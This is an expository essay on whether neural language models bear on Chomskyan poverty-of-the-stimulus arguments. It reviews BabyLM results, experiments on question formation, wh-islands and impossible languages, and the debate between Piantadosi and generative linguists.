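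Another test from the first challenge measures bias directly. The experimenter trains a model to sort sentences where two rules give the same answer, then checks which rule it has adopted. One rule might concern the surface, such as whether "the" comes before "a", and the other the structure, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing". Most of the 2023 entries tended to follow the surface rule, but the winner in the larger division had a weak bias towards the structural one.

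Making the training data more like what children hear has not helped much. GPT-2 scored the same on BLiMP whether it was trained on 4.3 million words of CHILDES or of Wikipedia, though in Yang's experiments it did better with a child-oriented collection. Bazin and colleagues infer that networks and children learn differently. They may be right, but their inference assumes that speech to children is especially good for learning syntax, and developmental psychologists disagree about that. Tsimane children in the Bolivian Amazon hear very little speech directed at them.

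The organisers also tried supplying some of a child's other advantages. They let entrants train on images paired with text, and in 2025, as Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues announced in *BabyLM Turns 3*, they added a division in which a model could learn from a teacher. Choshen and colleagues report that no entry using images beat the organisers' own baseline models, and that no entry with a teacher beat the best text-only ones. These results make it harder to attribute the networks' shortfall simply to what text leaves out, but the attempts were too few and too early to show that sight and conversation are unimportant to children. For 2026 the organisers added a division for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese together, since nearly all the earlier evidence concerned English.

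### Forming yes-or-no questions

Chomsky's best-known example of the poverty of the stimulus is the rule that turns "my walrus can giggle" into "can my walrus giggle?" A child who hears only simple pairs like this could adopt either of two rules:

- **Linear rule:** move the first auxiliary verb in the sentence to the front.
- **Hierarchical rule:** move the auxiliary of the main clause to the front.

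The hierarchical and linear rules give different questions for "my walrus that will eat can giggle". The hierarchical rule produces the correct question, "can my walrus that will eat giggle?" The linear rule moves "will" because it comes first, producing "will my walrus that eat can giggle?" Children consistently settle on the hierarchical rule. Chomsky argued that children may never hear a sentence that rules out the linear rule, so they must be unable to consider it. In 2002, Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz disputed that such sentences are missing from children's experience.

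In *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) trained networks on 120,000 sentences from an invented fragment of English with 66 words. Each sentence ended with a marker indicating whether the network should repeat it or turn it into a question. The researchers deliberately included sentences with a relative clause attached to the subject only as sentences to repeat. They then tested whether the networks could turn such sentences into questions.

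They tested three kinds of recurrent network, including the LSTM, each with and without attention, a mechanism that lets the network use information from earlier steps in processing its input. They trained 100 copies of each of the six designs, from different random starting values, on each of two versions of the language, for a total of 1,200 networks.

Even the best design produced the whole question correctly only about 13 per cent of the time. Many of the failures were errors such as repeating or confusing words. McCoy and colleagues therefore looked only at the first word, which is enough to tell the two rules apart. One design, the gated recurrent unit (GRU) with attention, usually began the question with the main-clause auxiliary. The same design without attention used the sentence's first auxiliary nearly every time, and so did most of the LSTMs.

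The second version of the language replaced words like "can" and "will", which never change, with "do" and "does", which have to agree with their subjects. Agreement gives the learner an extra clue that structure matters. With this version, all six designs became more likely to choose the main-clause auxiliary.

This weakens Chomsky's claim that a learner must be unable to consider linear rules, because the GRU with attention could have learned one but did not. The experiment still supports Hornstein's more general point, perhaps better than anything he cited himself. All six designs received the same sentences and generalized differently, so the sentences alone did not determine the rule. Even copies of one design often generalized differently. Most of the LSTMs with attention did badly, for example, but one was nearly perfect. The rule therefore also depended on things the networks had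 not learned, including, for copies of one design, the random numbers each started with.

McCoy and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to identify the main auxiliary from a network's internal summary of a sentence. It worked well for the LSTMs, even though they moved the wrong word. Those networks had the structural information they needed but learned the wrong rule. Both rules fitted everything in their training, so this was a failure of bias in Hornstein's sense.

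A 66-word language is very different from what children hear, and children don't hear statements paired with the questions made from them. Yedetore, Linzen, Frank and McCoy (2023) therefore trained LSTMs and transformers on 9.6 million words of CHILDES in *How poor is the stimulus?* As Bazin and colleagues note, the networks failed to follow the hierarchical rule. Their behaviour fitted the linear rule better. They may have failed because they had too little data, since 9.6 million words is only about a year of a child's input. The PoSH-BENCH results make that less likely, because GPT-2 trained on five years' worth did no better on questions.

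Hornstein would still be winning his bet on this construction. No standard network in these experiments learned the rule from realistic speech to children. The 2018 result suggests that what these networks lack could be something fairly general, such as a different way of looking back over the sentence, rather than a rule about grammar.

### Wh-questions

In a wh-question, a word such as "what" stands at the front and leaves a gap in its usual position. "I know what the children devoured after lunch" is fine because "what" is understood as the object of "devoured". "I know that the children devoured after lunch" is bad because "devoured" has no object. The wh-word and its gap can be any distance apart, but certain structures, called islands, block the connection. For example, English speakers reject "what did you hear the rumour that the children devoured?"

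Some generative linguists had predicted that statistics would fail here. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2015 article in which Martin Everaert and others said that statistical methods could not distinguish "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from the ungrammatical "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" unless somebody built in the right formal structures.

Ethan Wilcox, Richard Futrell and Roger Levy tested language models on such dependencies in *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability* (2023). They measured surprisal, which is how unexpected a model finds a word:

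surprisal = −log₂ *p*

where *p* is the probability the model gave the word. In the examples above, the word "after" reveals the gap. Suppose a model gives it a probability of 1/4 following "what" and 1/32 following "that". The surprisals are 2 and 5 bits, and the difference of 3 bits measures how far "what" has led the model to expect a gap. Inside an island, the difference should shrink. Wilcox and colleagues found that it did, and concluded that their results counted against the poverty of the stimulus for this construction.

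Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir replied in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus* (2024) with two harder cases. One was the parasitic gap. "You burned the letter without opening" is unacceptable, but "which letter did you burn without opening?" is acceptable because the first gap licenses the second. The other involves two joined clauses, which must either both have a gap or both lack one. "I know what Mary bought and John sold" is therefore acceptable, but "I know what Mary bought and John sold the car" is not. Bazin and colleagues report that the networks Yedetore had trained on CHILDES did hardly better than chance on these cases.

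Lan and colleagues then added artificial examples of both constructions to the training text, and one of the models improved considerably. So that model could learn the pattern and had failed for lack of examples. This is good evidence that the constructions are too rare in such text for a model of that kind to learn them. It is weaker evidence about children, because the model had about one year's worth of words, while the adults who accept these sentences have had decades of listening and reading.

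The two results are compatible. Wilcox and colleagues showed that word prediction can teach a network much about wh-questions, including some of the restrictions that Everaert had thought could not be learned this way. Lan and colleagues showed that this knowledge did not cover everything a speaker knows.

### Languages that people could not learn

Chomsky also objects that networks would learn impossible languages as readily as English. These are languages with rules that no human language has, such as one that places a word by counting. If he is right, even a network that learned English perfectly from a child's input would not help explain why human languages are as they are. Bowers and colleagues, whom Bever and colleagues quote, argue similarly that people have biases that help them learn natural languages and hinder them with unstructured ones, and that networks lack these biases.

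Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this prediction in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They trained small GPT-2 models on altered versions of BabyLM text. In some versions, they shuffled the words of each sentence. In others, they kept English word order but moved the marker of a verb's number four words later. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions, contrary to Chomsky's claim.

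But the shuffled languages are not a very demanding test. Shuffling destroys the connections between neighbouring words, so almost any system that predicts words from their context will do worse on them. The counting rule is closer to what Chomsky had in mind, and the models' disadvantage on it was much smaller.

Later experiments with more languages have been less favourable to the networks. In *Anything Goes?* (2025), Xiulin Yang and colleagues tested GPT-2 on 12 languages and found that it mostly learned a real language more easily than impossible versions of that language. But it learned some impossible languages more easily than some real ones. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), Imry Ziv, working with Lan, Chemla and Katzir, tried a wider range of alterations and found that GPT-2 usually learned the real and impossible versions equally easily.

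Chomsky was wrong that networks learn languages equally well whatever their structure, since they have trouble with the most disordered ones. He may still be right about the subtler cases, where networks' learning biases match ours poorly. All these experiments used GPT-2, a design from 2019, and the 2018 work on question formation showed how much a single design change can alter a network's biases. Bowers has also pointed out that children sometimes create new, well-structured languages of their own and networks do not, a difference that none of these tests measures.

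## Whether language models can count as theories of human language

Hornstein argued in 2017 that even a perfect imitation of a speaker would explain nothing if nobody understood how it worked. The psychologist Steven Piantadosi took nearly the opposite view in *Modern language models refute Chomsky’s approach to language* (2023), arguing that language models are the best theories of language anyone has. Several generative linguists replied within months.

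### How Piantadosi gets from performance to refutation

He begins his case with what the models can do. Early in 2023 he asked ChatGPT for a short story explaining how an ant could sink an aircraft carrier. It wrote a coherent one, and a web search found no match for the text after the opening sentence. On SyntaxGym, a collection of grammatical tests, a version of GPT-2 had scored nearly 90 per cent, and generative linguists had not entered a grammar of their own.

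To show that such models are theories, Piantadosi compares training to a choice between laws of physics. Suppose a physicist does not know whether gravity weakens with distance, *r*, or with the square of distance, and puts both possibilities into one equation:

*F* = *α* × 1/*r* + (1 − *α*) × 1/*r*²

If the measurements fit best when *α* is 1, doubling the distance halves the force. If they fit best when *α* is 0, doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. Finding the best *α* therefore amounts to choosing a theory. Piantadosi argues that training a network does the same over a vast range of possible theories, except that nobody has written them down beforehand. He grants that the winning theory is hard to read. One could also write the equation above as

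*F* = (*α*(*r* − 1) + 1) / log((eʳ)ʳ)

The denominator is a roundabout way of writing *r*², so the two equations always give the same force, but it is harder to see what *α* does in the second.

He then lists the Chomskyan assumptions that he thinks the models refute. Chomsky treats syntax as separate from meaning, calls the probability of a sentence a useless notion, describes grammar with discrete rules, and looks for a minimal operation, such as Merge, that underlies grammar. Above all, Chomsky holds that children could not learn a grammar without innate constraints. Engineers built none of these assumptions into language models, yet the models write grammatical English.

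Piantadosi also argued that language and thought must be separable, because the models of 2023 wrote fluently but reasoned poorly. Models have since become much better at reasoning, so the main evidence for this claim now comes from people with aphasia, who can often reason well despite severe damage to their language.

He concludes that a learner can acquire grammar without innate grammatical constraints, which a single working example would be enough to establish. He also concludes that whatever makes the models succeed is the most promising account of human language, which would take more evidence. Rawski and Baumont replied that this second conclusion rests on a fallacy, because a model that behaves as people do may work quite differently.

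Piantadosi answered that science rarely deduces its theories from data, and that successful predictions make a theory more probable. That is true, but a successful prediction favours a theory over its rivals only if they predict something else. A network trained to continue English text should produce English whether or not it works like a speaker's mind.

Kodner, Payne and Heinz, in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023), object to the gravity example. They argue that the physicist already had two laws, both from an existing theory, and used the fitting procedure only to choose between them. They also point out that neural networks can now predict how three bodies move under one another's gravity, a problem with no general formula, and that nobody wants to replace Newtonian physics with those networks.

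This is a good objection to calling a finished model a theory, since no one can read a law from its billions of parameters. It has less force against treating the model's design and the way it learns as a theory. For example, one can hypothesize that a learner which only predicts words will come to respect constituents, and this could have turned out to be false. Kodner and colleagues consider such claims too general to explain much about language.

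### Probability and what a speaker knows

A language model assigns probabilities to strings of words, whereas a generative grammar describes a speaker's competence. Futrell and Mahowald illustrate the difference with GPT-2, which gives "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times as probable because its words are more common.

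Minimal pairs control for this, but a model can still pass for the wrong reason. Kodner and colleagues found that in two-thirds of BLiMP's subject-verb agreement sentences, the subject is right next to the verb. In the rest, the verb always agrees with the first noun in the sentence. A model that matched the verb to the first noun would score 100 per cent. Marvin and Linzen's test is less vulnerable to this shortcut, since it includes sentences like "the farmer that the parents love swims", where "love" agrees with "parents" rather than the first noun, "farmer". Their network did well on this construction.

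Danny Fox and Roni Katzir made a more fundamental objection in 2024. They argued that people make mistakes in agreement but have an error-free competence underneath, whereas a network has only its error-prone performance. Futrell and Mahowald reply that researchers can draw the same distinction inside a network by separating the information it holds from its success in using that information. In the LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied, for example, the units that track grammatical number were nearly always right even when the network answered wrongly. Futrell and Mahowald add that linguists don't observe human competence either, but infer it from what people say and how they judge sentences, and can make the same inference about a machine.

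Those judgments are often a matter of degree, which reopens the question that divided Hornstein and Norvig in 2012. Lappin, with Jey Han Lau and Alexander Clark, argued in 2017 that speakers' knowledge of grammar is itself probabilistic. They used software to translate English sentences into another language and back, which damaged the sentences to varying degrees, and asked people online to rate the results. The ratings correlated with the probabilities that fairly simple language models gave the sentences, once those probabilities were corrected for sentence length and word frequency.

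Jon Sprouse and colleagues replied in 2018 by testing two of these models on examples from linguistics journals and a textbook, and on rearrangements of "colorless green ideas sleep furiously". The models predicted some of the gradation in people's ratings, but they missed many of the plain contrasts between good and bad sentences that existing grammars capture.

Hornstein's claim that graded judgments are compatible with a categorical grammar survives this dispute. Psychologists found in the 1980s that people rate some even numbers as better examples of even numbers than others, although no even number is more even than another. Sentence ratings could be graded for similar reasons. But the claim is hard to test, because a categorical grammar predicts graded ratings only when combined with an account of memory, word frequency and plausibility. The 2017 models at least predicted degrees of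 acceptability. They were also tiny by current standards, so their failures on the plain contrasts are weak evidence of what a probabilistic model can do now.

Some judgments are hardly graded at all. In a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, Bjarki Ármannsson and colleagues describe a pattern of gender agreement in Icelandic for which native speakers accepted 99 per cent of the grammatical sentences and 0.3 per cent of the ungrammatical ones. They also tested language models that were current in 2024. The best reached 57 per cent accuracy, and almost all the others did worse than chance. The speakers' responses fit Hornstein's observation that speakers have firm judgments about much of their language. The models' scores are a reason not to base a theory of language on how well models do in English.

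### Why languages are the way they are

Generative linguists want a theory to explain why languages have certain properties and lack others. Fong (2024), in *The Generative enterprise is alive*, gives the example "the bombing of the cities was criminal", where the verb agrees with "bombing", although "cities" is closer. Similarly, in "carefully, the mechanic who fixed the car packed his tools", the adverb modifies "packed", although "fixed" is closer. Languages do not relate words by picking the nearest one, even though that would be easier and any child can pick the first bead on a string.

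Chomsky's explanation uses two operations. Merge builds the phrase "the bombing of the cities" out of smaller phrases. Minimal Search then searches the phrase from the top and stops at the first item with the feature it needs, here the singular number of "bombing". Since "cities" is deeper in the phrase, the search never reaches it. On this account, grammar cannot use rules based on word order. Kodner and colleagues add that such a theory makes predictions about languages nobody has studied. For example, no language should have a verb that always agrees with the third noun in the sentence.

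Nothing comparable follows from a model getting English agreement right. Bever and colleagues therefore call neural networks engineering achievements but poor models of mind and brain, partly because the networks learn from text alone, without an infant's biology or maturation.

Piantadosi replies that Chomsky's explanations are shallow too. Chomsky and Robert Berwick say that language has its form because Merge is the simplest possible operation, but Piantadosi objects that they never show it is simpler than alternatives such as the rules of a cellular automaton. He argues that one could just as well declare the transformer the simplest system that can handle language. He adds that every explanation leaves some assumption unexplained, and that Newton's laws, for example, do not explain why those are the laws.

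This is fair criticism of the claim about simplicity. But even if nobody can say why humans have Merge and Minimal Search, the two still explain agreement and adverbs together. Piantadosi's own suggestions about why languages are as they are, such as pressure to communicate efficiently and limits on memory, come from other linguists, not from how language models work.

Language models can, however, help test such suggestions. Futrell and Mahowald describe work by Michael Hahn and colleagues (2020), who used neural networks to measure how easily a listener could predict each word and recover a sentence's structure under different possible grammars. The grammars that did best on both measures shared certain word-order patterns that recur across the world's languages. The networks served as a tool for testing the theory that languages adapt to their users' needs, not as the theory itself.

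Researchers also disagree about how many universal properties need explaining. In a 2023 reply to Piantadosi, Katzir named several. One concerns words such as "every" and "some". To check whether every dog barks, one need only look at dogs, and the corresponding words in other languages are said to work the same way. Another is that no language has palindromic sound patterns. Piantadosi answered that general features of learning or memory might explain both. He has also argued that proving a universal statistically would take about 500 independent languages, probably more than exist. By that standard, neither side could establish a universal by counting languages.

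Experiments on people could settle more, but there are few. In their commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, Johan Bolhuis, Andrea Moro, Stephen Crain and Fong cite a 2003 brain-imaging study in which German speakers learned both real rules of Italian and Japanese and made-up rules that no language has. Only the real rules engaged a language area of the brain. Futrell and Mahowald point out that the participants learned both kinds of rule equally accurately, and that the difference may reflect a lack of practice with the made-up ones. The explanation that some languages are unlearnable therefore rests on little evidence about human learners.

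### Positions in between

The linguist Marco Baroni agrees with Piantadosi that neural networks are linguistic theories, but denies that they are blank slates. He thinks each design has its own strong biases, so an LSTM and a transformer are different theories of how a learner generalizes. Piantadosi cited Baroni's claim that the networks are theories, and Kodner and colleagues complained that he had left out the point about biases. Piantadosi later conceded that "relatively unconstrained" would have described the models better than "unconstrained".

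Kodner and colleagues then ask what a network's biases are, if not a form of universal grammar. Piantadosi replies that biases would count as universal grammar only if they were specific to language and resembled what Chomsky proposed. Hornstein's own argument from 2018 supports Piantadosi, because if every learner must have some unlearned structure, finding some in a transformer is not evidence for universal grammar.

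The two sides also disagree about whether a learner must rule out most hypotheses from the start. Kodner and colleagues cite mathematical results showing that no method can learn every computable language from a feasible amount of data and computation. Piantadosi had cited a proof by Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi that an ideal learner could learn any computable language from examples alone, but their learner performs calculations that no computer can carry out. Futrell and Mahowald reply that a learner can favor some hypotheses without ruling out the others.

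Error on new data often rises as a model grows, then falls again once the model is well past the size at which it could memorize all its training data. Statisticians used to expect a model with that many parameters to memorize its data and generalize badly. Very flexible networks seem biased toward simple solutions, although they could represent complicated ones. This is consistent with the mathematics, since a strong bias can guide a learner just as a restriction can. But it removes a reason to think that children must be unable to consider the wrong grammars.

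Futrell and Mahowald nevertheless defend grammatical theory against Piantadosi, using an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Aliens who could predict every human movement from the physics of atoms, but had no notion of beliefs or desires, would know that a person was about to enter a coffee shop without understanding that the person wanted coffee. Someone who traced agreement through thousands of artificial neurons without the idea of a grammatical subject would be in much the same position. Dennett calls useful simplifications such as beliefs and desires real patterns. Grammar could be a real pattern whether or not any of it is innate, and it has already proved useful, since experimenters have used linguists' distinctions to decide what to look for in networks.

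Bolhuis and his co-authors reject even this compromise and call large language models useless for linguistics, mainly because the models analyse strings of words, while the human mind builds hierarchical structures that determine meaning. But this describes the models' input, and children receive strings too. Chomsky, as Fong quotes him, finds it puzzling that children ignore the order they hear and use structures they never hear. Researchers have to examine a network to find out whether it also builds structure.

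Cristiano Chesi, a generative linguist, thought that his colleagues deserved some of Piantadosi's criticism. In the title of an article, he asked whether this was the end of generative linguistics as we know it, and he called for complete, explicit formal theories and a standard set of data on which to compare them. Fong replied that linguists have built working programs from generative theories, including some of his own, though he grants that the theories are too incomplete for the programs to cover much of a language. He answered the question in Chesi's title with Chomsky's remark that linguists now study far more languages, in far greater depth, than they once did. That is an achievement, but it does not show which theory best accounts for the results.

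### What a working copy can show

Hornstein limited his mimicry argument to systems that nobody can interpret, so it no longer applies to agreement, where researchers have found part of the mechanism. The argument has another weakness even for opaque networks. He thought a mimic would teach us nothing because native speakers can already do everything it does. But native speakers cannot show whether learning a grammar requires innate grammatical knowledge, because the dispute is about whether they have any. With a network, by contrast, engineers know what they built in and, if they control the training text, what it learned from.

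Ben Ambridge, who studies how children acquire language, makes a similar point in his commentary on Futrell and Mahowald. He would uninvent large language models if he could, but he calls them an existence proof that a learner can acquire a productive grammar without starting from abstract rules or categories.

An experiment by Kabir Ahuja and colleagues (2025), which Futrell and Mahowald describe, shows how specific such a proof can be. They trained networks on English-like text in which every subject stood next to its verb, so the text never showed whether a verb agrees with its subject or with the nearest noun. The networks still preferred "the key to the cabinets is" to "the key to the cabinets are". No one could run this experiment on a child, and its result does not depend on understanding how the networks work internally.

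Generativists answer that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Kodner and colleagues compare jets with birds, and a digital clock with an analogue one that looks identical from outside. The philosopher Rosa Cao gave Piantadosi the example of two students who pass an exam, one by understanding the material and the other by cheating. On this view, a network's success supports it as a model of people only if there is independent reason to think it works the way they do.

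The errors neural networks make with past tenses give some reason to doubt that they model how children learn language. Kodner and colleagues report that children wrongly regularize verbs, as in "feeled", in about 5 to 10 per cent of cases, but English-speaking children make the opposite error, such as "wang" as the past tense of "wing", less than 0.2 per cent of the time. Modern networks form past tenses far more accurately than those of the 1980s, but they still do not reproduce this imbalance.

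Futrell and Mahowald answer with a principle that Cao herself proposed with Daniel Yamins: harder problems have fewer solutions, so two systems that solve the same hard problem probably have something in common. This has worked well for vision, where networks trained to recognize objects developed stages resembling those in primate brains. It is less convincing for language models trained on trillions of words, because much of the difficulty for a child is having so little to learn from.

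Still, the comparison with jets does not refute the existence proof. A jet reveals little about how birds fly, but it would refute the claim that flight requires feathers. Some generative linguists had made claims of that kind. The syntax textbook Piantadosi used as an undergraduate offered a proof that parts of syntax must be innate because nobody could learn an infinite, productive system. Large language models count against that claim, however they work. They do not refute the narrower claim that nobody could learn such a system from what a child hears.

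Hornstein himself in effect asked for an existence proof when he offered sceptics his bet in 2018. A network that learned a grammar from the input a child receives, without grammar-like assumptions, would meet his demand even if nobody could explain how it worked.
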